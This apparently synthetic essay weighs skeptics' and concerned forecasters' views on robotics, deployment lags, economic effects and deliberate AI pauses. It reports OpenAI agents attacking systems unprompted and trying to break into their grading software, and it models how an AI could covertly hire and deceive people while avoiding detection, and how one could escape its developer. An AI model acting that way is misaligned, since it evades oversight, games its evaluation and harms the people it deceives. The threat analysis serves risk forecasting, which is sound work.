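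Two longer-term forecasts are also fairly cautious. The Star's *Robots could soon be able to take care of these household tasks* (2023) reports a survey in which AI experts expected robots to be able to do 39% of household tasks by 2033. Zee News' *Next 5 years will shape robotics future* reports four possible futures for robotics by 2031 described by the World Economic Forum. The Forum thought the two most likely were that robots would spread steadily through places such as ports, warehouses and mines, or that they would disappoint people and lose investment. It described a future in which robots also help widely in hospitals and on building sites as desirable but distant.

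### A model Ferrari

In the 2023 study, the median skeptic gave a robot a 5% chance of assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari by 2030, and the median concerned participant gave it a 20% chance. A single success would count.

Rosenberg and colleagues also ranked the members of each group by how informative each member would find the answer. The person in the middle of each ranking gave a forecast quite different from the group's median forecast. Flint, the median skeptic by this measure, gave the robot a 75% chance, and Yael, the median concerned participant, gave it 33%.

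| | Flint (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a robot builds the car by 2030 | 75% | 33% |
| Chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 | 1.1% | 17.5% |
| The same, if a robot builds the car | 1.1% | 21% |
| The same, if no robot does | 1.1% | 15.8% |

Flint was much more confident than Yael that a robot would build the model car, but would not have changed the risk forecast either way. When the final survey asked for the skeptics' best arguments, Flint wrote that AI would first need "major physical penetration in our lives". One robot building one model in a laboratory falls far short of that. Everyone in the concerned group, including Yael, would have become more worried if a robot had built the car. Flint thought this was likely and only Yael would have reacted to it, so the answer would probably have widened their disagreement.

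A skeptic can therefore accept rapid progress in robotics and still expect humans to stay in control for centuries. Robots that can do physical work would remove one obstacle to AI that surpasses humans in every domain, but Flint was waiting for robots that people depend on everywhere.

### If AI does 95% of the work

Suppose a project takes a team 100 weeks, and AI becomes able to do 95 weeks' worth of it instantly. If the team does the rest at the old speed, it still needs five weeks, so the project goes 20 times as fast. However good AI gets at its own part,

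greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the work left to people)

| Share left to people | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times |
| 5% | 20 times |
| 1% | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 1,000 times |

If a 20-fold speed-up applied to everything, a century of change would happen in five years. That is hard to reconcile with the skeptics' expectation that the world would remain recognisable.

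But AI that beats people in 95% of domains might not do 95% of the work. If the remaining 5% take up a fifth of people's working time, the limit is fivefold. The calculation also holds only if the team can do whatever work is left. If a building firm with 95 office workers and five electricians hands all its office work to AI, its costs fall, but it can't wire more houses until somebody trains more electricians.

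The share left to people is also unlikely to stay at 5%. If it halves every two years, it will be below 0.2% after ten years, and the greatest possible speed-up will be 640-fold. But each remaining task may be harder to automate than the last. If the first halving takes two years and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the share will take 62 years to fall below 0.2%, and people will still do about 0.03% of the work after 350 years.

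If the last tasks get harder to automate in this way, that could explain the skeptics' gap of at least 350 years. But even in this example, AI does 99% of the work within nine years of reaching 95%. People could remain the main force in the world for centuries after that only if the few tasks they still did were unusually important.

The few tasks left to humans might be important ones. A president can decide in an afternoon whether to go to war, so people could do almost none of the work and still hold most of the power. But people might keep such decisions by choice, long after AI could make better ones. This would delay the displacement of humans without delaying all-domain AI. The remaining tasks delay all-domain AI only if AI can't do some of them as well as people.

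### Self-driving cars

The skeptics compared the long tail of tasks to the history of self-driving cars. Google began developing them in 2009, and in 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin expected ordinary people to be able to use them within five years. Google's project became Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but it did not.

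Waymo grew from about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 by 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that it was open to the public in 14 cities by September. Hubbard (2026) counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, although the cars carried no passenger for nearly half their miles.

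At this scale, rare problems happen every day. If cars got into difficulty on one ride in 10,000, California would have about five incidents a day, and at one ride in 100 it would have 510. A demonstration can look excellent at either rate, which helps explain why people who saw good demonstrations in 2012 expected the service too soon.

The California ban illustrates the problem of rare situations. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The state's motor vehicle department said cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones and called this an immediate threat to public safety. Waymo stopped all freeway trips but kept driving passengers on city streets.

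A company can make money from robots by using them only in situations they handle well. AI that surpasses humans in every domain would have to handle the other situations too. Many years may therefore pass between the first useful robot in an occupation and one that is better than people at all of it.

LEAP asked what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in self-driving cars with no person ready to take over. It was 0.27% in late 2024. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year, which gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the experts expected 20% by the end of 2030 and the public 12%. The experts' forecast for 2030 was therefore close to Mayland's, but they expected faster growth through 2027 than afterward.

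Waymo has grown tenfold since May 2024, but part of that growth came before LEAP's starting point, so it doesn't settle which forecast is better. The freeway ban illustrates Mayland's concern about accidents and regulation. One year without growth would reduce his forecast for 2030 from 17.3% to 8.6%.

The history of self-driving cars supports a wait of decades for AI to master the hardest physical work. It gives little support to a wait of centuries, since self-driving services arrived years late but are now growing fast. Other physical jobs could take more or less time than driving. Roads have markings and rules, and companies can map them in advance, whereas a plumber often doesn't know what is behind a wall. But a robot that folds a shirt badly doesn't endanger anyone, so its makers can release it much earlier and learn from its mistakes.

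### Acting through people and computers

The concerned thought AI could become dangerous long before robots were good enough to replace plumbers. Quentin saw many ways to lose control of AI that did not involve robots. Quentin expected an AI to be able to act through computer systems or through people, willing or not, and thought a government might use an AI against its enemies and then lose control of it.

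People already do paid work for clients they have never met. An AI with money could hire some of them, persuade others that its cause was good, and deceive the rest. Its main difficulty would be secrecy. Suppose it needs 20 helpers, and each has an independent 5% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%

If the AI divides the work into errands that look harmless, each helper might have only a 0.5% chance of noticing anything. The chance that someone reports it then falls to about 10%. Whether an AI can use people to do its work therefore depends on how many it needs and how much each has to know.

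The skeptics expected such plans to face obstacles. Dean thought that deceiving people would use up an AI's resources and complicate its behaviour, and that people would catch any system that was not yet superintelligent. Hank and Kim expected people to fight back as the threat became clearer. Many skeptics also thought it would be very difficult even for a capable AI to kill everyone quickly. Hired helpers might release a pathogen, but somebody would still have to reach the survivors on remote islands and in bunkers.

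The skeptics' best argument is probably that AI depends on people for upkeep. Ash knew from experience how hard it is to keep machines running. An AI needs chips, electricity and cooling, and people currently mine the metals, repair the power lines and replace the broken parts. An AI that killed these people would soon stop working unless robots could take over. Blake thought an AI would have easier options than violence, since it could use humanity without defeating it.

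Vincent, in the concerned group, accepted that an AI might find a role for people for a while, but expected that people would eventually become obsolete and that the AI would then get rid of them or stop providing for them. Both sides could therefore be right about different periods. People could be safe while the AI needs their labour and in danger once it has enough robots.

An AI's need for people to maintain it protects them only if the AI plans ahead and cares whether it survives, so it doesn't protect them from a reckless AI or from a person who uses AI to make a weapon. People will also resist only if they notice that something is wrong. They may not resist an AI that does what they ask and slowly takes over more of their decisions because its advice is good.

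### Which outcomes need robots

| Outcome | Are robots necessary? |
|---|---|
| Powerful AI | No, because its definition covers only mental work |
| All-domain AI | Yes, if physical work counts, but a few very good ones would be enough |
| A devastating cyberattack | No |
| A pathogen made with people's help | No |
| AI displacing humans as the main force | Not if people carry out its decisions |
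| AI that can survive without people | Yes, in very large numbers |

Slow progress in robotics is therefore a strong reason to expect all-domain AI later than powerful AI, but it gives little reason to feel safe in the meantime. It matters most for how soon AI could operate without any human help, which also depends on how fast factories can make robots. One forecaster in Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers* points out that replacing seven million workers would take a lot of robots, even if the robots were good enough.

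If factories made 500,000 robots a year and each robot replaced one worker, replacing seven million people would take 14 years and replacing a billion would take 2,000. If robots wore out after ten years, no more than five million would ever be working at once, so factories could never replace a billion people at that rate. But if production doubled every year, factories would have made seven million robots in about four years and a billion in about 11. Robots that can build and repair other robots would make such growth much easier, so large-scale replacement could come soon after they exist.

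## Deployment lags and deliberate delay

A company that built a perfect robot plumber would still have to find customers, insure the robot and satisfy building inspectors. The skeptics expected delays like these to hold AI back long after it became capable. How much these delays matter to a forecast depends on whether it predicts when a system will exist, when its maker will sell it, when most people who could use it will do so, or when they will have reorganised their work around it.

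An AI system can exist long before it is released or widely used. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general sale for about four months, from February to June 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that outsiders may be slow to find out what the most powerful AIs can do if companies don't release them quickly. A forecast of powerful AI or all-domain AI is met once such a system exists, while effects on economic growth and employment depend mostly on wide use and reorganised work.

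### What factories had to change

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about 20 more years to supply half, and the large gains in productivity came in the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to every machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in a new single-storey building. Few owners wanted to abandon a working factory to do this.

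Economists would call the new building a complementary investment, meaning something else a firm has to pay for before a technology is worth much. AI also requires complementary investments, such as tidy records and software that lets an agent use a firm's systems.

Companies also have to reorganise. The law firm Lewis Silkin gives the example of a team that uses AI to write a business proposal in minutes, then waits as long as before for colleagues to approve it. If writing used to take five days and approval ten, the customer now waits ten days instead of 15. *The Leadership Challenge In AI Transformation* (2026), by the same firm, is mostly about such problems.

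Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports on companies that have adopted AI aggressively. In almost all of them, a few teams of two or three people had become ten to a hundred times more productive. But these teams intruded on the work of the legal, marketing and sales departments, which led to infighting instead of a company-wide gain.

Law and liability also cause delays. A hospital that has to pay compensation for a missed tumour will probably keep a doctor checking the AI's readings, even if the doctor rarely finds a mistake. Some people will also avoid AI out of habit for as long as they can, which is roughly what Blake, one of the skeptics, meant by generational resistance to change.

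In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that, on average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that even very powerful technologies can take decades to reshape an economy.

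The average lag of 45 years is probably longer than countries will take to start using AI. It includes poor countries and old technologies such as steamships, and newer technologies have spread faster. Anyone with a phone can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out. But the average covers only the time until a country first uses a technology, and factory owners needed decades more to make the most of electricity. Even if we add all 45 years to 2045, when the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans, we get 2090, which is still 360 years before the skeptics' date.

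### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known modern case for a long deployment lag in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they don't mean unimportant. The magazine *Prospect* contrasts their paper with Daniel Kokotajlo's far more alarming views.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better AI method changes nothing until somebody turns it into a product, people adopt it, and organisations change how they work. Each of these steps can happen only so fast, and the limits are strictest where mistakes do the most harm. For example, one company sold hospitals a tool to warn of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, but outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases. Repeated failures like this give hospitals good reason to test every new tool slowly.

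Their argument also suggests that deployment lags would delay all-domain AI itself as well as its effects. If developers can find out what goes wrong in a hospital only by using AI in one, they have to start with small, safe tasks and expand gradually. If an AI must pass a two-year trial at each of five levels of responsibility, it needs ten years to learn the whole job, however fast its designers work.

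That only works for skills that AI can't learn elsewhere. In 2025 it was reasonable to think that most difficult work required such skills. Since then, AI has mastered mathematics and much of programming without anyone having to reorganise first, although both are unusually easy to practise on a computer.

Kapoor and Narayanan have since written a new statement of their position with Rishi Bommasani, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change, more than AI's capabilities, will limit how fast society is transformed.

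They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. In medicine, for example, some AI company leaders expect AI to cure most diseases soon, while their opponents reply that the slow part is clinical trials, which take years. If discovery takes four years and testing takes eight, instant discovery shortens the wait only from 12 years to eight.

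Kapoor and colleagues accept the point about trials but ask whether people could speed them up, for example by doing some of the testing in computer simulations. The lag is therefore partly a matter of choice, so we can't just assume that AI will need the 40 years that factories did. In the example, a regulator that halves the testing time saves as many years as an AI that discovers drugs instantly.

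AI might also need less reorganisation than electricity did. Factory owners had to learn how to use electric motors, but an AI that could do everything a remote worker does could join a firm as any new employee does, with an email account and a manager on its first day. Mollick thinks current AI falls short of this partly because companies have designed it to work with one person at a time. If existing firms refuse to change, new ones that rely on AI from the start may take their customers, though not in fields such as medicine and law, where a newcomer needs a licence.

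### Fast uptake, small effects

People have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electric motors, but its effects on the economy are still small.

| Uptake | Effects |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023, and OpenAI had 1.2 billion across its products in September 2026 | US output per hour rose 2.1% in a year, at the low end of its range over the past two years |
| OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026 | That is less than 0.1% of world output |
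| 44% of organisations are scaling up AI throughout the business, compared with 38% a year earlier | 12% of chief executives report that AI has both cut costs and raised revenue |
| People did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed US jobs is 19% below that of their peers |

The latest user count comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and the productivity figure comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' November 2026 release. Lewis Silkin takes the figures on organisations from McKinsey and those on chief executives from PwC. The revenue and share of tasks come from Todd's review of forecasts.

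The two columns are more compatible than they seem. If AI helps with 5.7% of work and speeds up that part by 30%, people save about 1.3% of their working time. Spread over three years, that adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is hard to detect because growth often varies by more than that for other reasons. If AI tripled the speed of half of all work, people would save a third of their time, and the effect would be obvious. So we can learn little from the small effects so far about what would happen if AI did most of the work.

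GDP figures are even harder to interpret. Building data centres adds to GDP before anyone uses them, so strong growth during a building boom isn't evidence that AI is making other firms more productive.

If AI has affected jobs, the effect is clearest among young people. The 19% gap comes from *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026), and the same economists had found a 13% relative decline in 2025. Karger and colleagues describe a Danish study that found a similar decline but no strong link to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. Other research found that employment had lagged in the sectors most exposed to AI but wages had not fallen. Firms may be using AI instead of hiring beginners, but a weaker economy or a change in how companies organise work could have caused some of the gap.

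### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about what AI would do to the American economy. They also asked for separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can replace any freelance software engineer or paralegal, and it can write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiate the contract for it. Robots can help in any home or factory. The AI must do all this as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI could do, and the researchers reminded people that regulation and social norms might delay its use.

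The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress. Yet the median member of every group expected the economy to grow by only 2.5% a year, compared with the 2% that official and private forecasters typically expect over the medium term. People who gave reasons mentioned adoption lags, an ageing population, government policy and shortages of infrastructure.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. An economy growing at that rate doubles in 20 years, compared with 41 years at the usual long-run forecast of 1.7%. The concerned participants in the 2023 study thought growth of 15% was fairly likely in at least one year by 2070. At that rate, the economy would double in five years. The economists also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Experts attributed about half of the fall,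 or roughly ten million jobs, to AI.

A lag alone does not easily explain such modest numbers. In the rapid scenario, firms would have had 20 years by 2050 to adopt AI that is better than people at most things and costs no more. Electric motors had spread widely in American factories within 40 years, even though someone had to make and install every motor. The economists may have expected the remaining human tasks to limit growth, or they may have found the scenario hard to take literally. Their forecasts varied much more in this scenario than overall, which suggests that many were unsure what would happen.

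Karger and colleagues also found that experts' long-run forecasts differed mostly because they disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would exist. Either kind of disagreement can make forecasts differ. If two economists agree that rapid progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one thinks it has a 20% chance and the other 60%, their forecasts differ by 0.4 points. If both think it has a 40% chance, but one expects it to add half a point and the other five, their forecasts differ by 1.8 points.

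Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth vary widely, and the skeptics and the concerned disagreed in the same way. In the work that Karger and colleagues review, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity growth by only about 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term, because many of the tasks AI can do are of low value or hard to automate reliably. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. Both estimates could be right, because Acemoglu's covers far weaker AI.

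### What a lag doesn't delay

A deployment lag postpones the effects that depend on wide use, but not the capability itself, its use inside the company that built it, or its misuse by a few people.

An AI company can start using a new model as soon as training ends. It doesn't need to persuade cautious customers to buy it, and its staff already know how to work with AI. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in only four years, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it helps build the next generation of AI. He runs Anthropic, so he has an interest in people believing this, but METR's independent assessment also found an acceleration at the company.

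Criminals don't have to wait for others to adopt AI either. A gang could use AI to break into hospitals while most firms still use it only to summarise meetings. An AI could also cause harm without anybody wanting it to. Amodei describes an incident in 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the software that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars.

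A long lag may even make such attacks worse, because defenders also need time to adopt AI. If attackers start using a new model within a month but a typical hospital takes two years to install better defences, the attackers have an advantage for 23 months. Someone who expects institutions to adapt slowly has reason to worry more about misuse, even if they worry less about sudden unemployment. Kapoor and colleagues call society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence against AI risks.

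The best objection to this reply is that AI's capability depends partly on how much people use it. AI companies need customers' money to buy chips, so if adoption disappoints investors, the next model may come later. But the two leading companies reached $100 billion in annualised revenue while people used AI for only a small fraction of their work. Companies can evidently earn enough for the next few models before the economy reorganises.

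AI companies may also gain less from using their own AI than Amodei expects. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. If this weakness lasts, it will slow the feedback loop inside these companies. But that would be a limit on what AI can do, which better AI could remove even if hospitals and banks adopted new technology no faster.

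### Three outcomes and a ten-year lag

Suppose AI that can do nearly all paid work exists in 2030 but takes ten years to come into wide use.

| Outcome | How long the lag delays it |
|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Up to about ten years, though many jobs go sooner |
| Faster AI research | Hardly at all, unless AI companies run short of money |
| Catastrophe caused by a few people, or by an AI acting alone | Hardly at all, once they can use the capability |
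| Catastrophe after people come to depend on AI everywhere | About ten years, perhaps more |

Job losses would probably be spread over the lag, with the most near the middle. New technologies tend to spread along an S-curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. If 10% of firms have adopted the AI soon after 2030 and 90% have ten years later, about 11% adopt it in the busiest year, around 2035. If each of them then needs only half its staff, 5.5% of all jobs disappear that year, not counting any new ones. In the United States, that would be nearly nine million jobs. A ten-year lag would therefore give governments much less than ten years to prepare.

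AI research would speed up almost immediately, because only the AI company would have to adopt the new system. By 2040, when most firms were using AI, they probably wouldn't be using the 2030 model. If AI had kept improving, they could skip several generations and adopt something far better, much as some countries went straight to mobile phones without building many landlines. That would make the eventual change more abrupt.

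A deployment lag would delay some catastrophes more than others. A few people can make a pathogen with AI's help, and an AI could try to escape from the company that trained it, long before most businesses use similar systems. But a catastrophe caused by people slowly handing control of armies, banks and governments to AI can't happen until they have handed it over. Slow adoption is good protection against that kind of catastrophe, and it also gives people time to notice that they are losing control.

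### Holding AI back on purpose

Companies and governments can also delay AI deliberately. In the 2023 study, the median skeptic put the chance that people would have developed powerful AI by 2100 but not deployed it widely at 20.4%, while the median concerned participant put it at 4%.

Some of that difference may come from timing. If the skeptics thought powerful AI was equally likely to arrive in any year up to 2100, and it takes ten years to spread, there would be a chance of about 12% that it arrived too late to be in wide use by 2100:

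0.9 × 10 / 77 = 0.12

That is more than half of the skeptics' 20.4%, even if no one chooses to hold AI back. If the concerned expected powerful AI much earlier, an ordinary lag would add almost nothing to their figure. The rest of the skeptics' figure could reflect bans, high costs or a belief that people would decide against using AI.

Keeping a system off the market also doesn't change what it can do. To delay all-domain AI, a company has to slow its training or research, as Anthropic recently did to some extent. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would start the main training of its next model in January instead of November. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. Anthropic wanted to protect its models better against theft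 and make them behave more reliably, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to this work. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the six-week delay to Anthropic's training run will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep looking for better methods during the delay, and the run can use whatever they find. Six weeks may seem long because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

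A rule about internal use could matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland gives median estimates for both.

| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to a Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
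| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A waiting period can delay the later milestone by more than its own length because each new model helps build its successor, so progress may be held up more than once. These estimates are very uncertain. The figures for the longer period assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which is generous. They also come from the AI Futures Project, whose main model did not predict the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

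Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic is keeping to its plan. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did delay something.

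### How long a pause could last

A company that slows down alone can't delay the most advanced AI by more than its lead. If it is three months ahead and stops for a year, a rival catches up after three months. The same applies to countries. Mathur reports Amodei's view that Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind American ones. On that estimate, a slowdown in the United States alone could gain at most about a year.

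Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree on a key question, whether a year is enough. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because current models are good enough to learn from. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, when researchers would have been studying systems too weak to deceive anyone. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so he thinks the United States should pause now and try to negotiate a joint slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian governments to build superintelligent AI first.

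The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement between the two countries that would pause the most advanced research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the necessary cooperation to a fairy tale, but argues that existing models could support years of innovation and growth even if research stopped today. If deployment lags are long, firms would therefore lose little from a pause, because they would still be learning to use the models they already have.

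A delay of a couple of years would move the concerned group's date from 2045 to about 2047. To reach the skeptics' 2450, governments would have to maintain a ban for centuries, and it would get harder to enforce as chips became cheaper. Even if nobody found a better training method, a dangerous model that cost $10 billion to train when the ban began would cost about $280 million after ten years and $8 million after 20, if the price of computation kept falling at its historical rate of 30% a year. Governments could slow that fall by also restricting chip production, but every country able to make advanced chips would have to cooperate for as long as the ban lasted.
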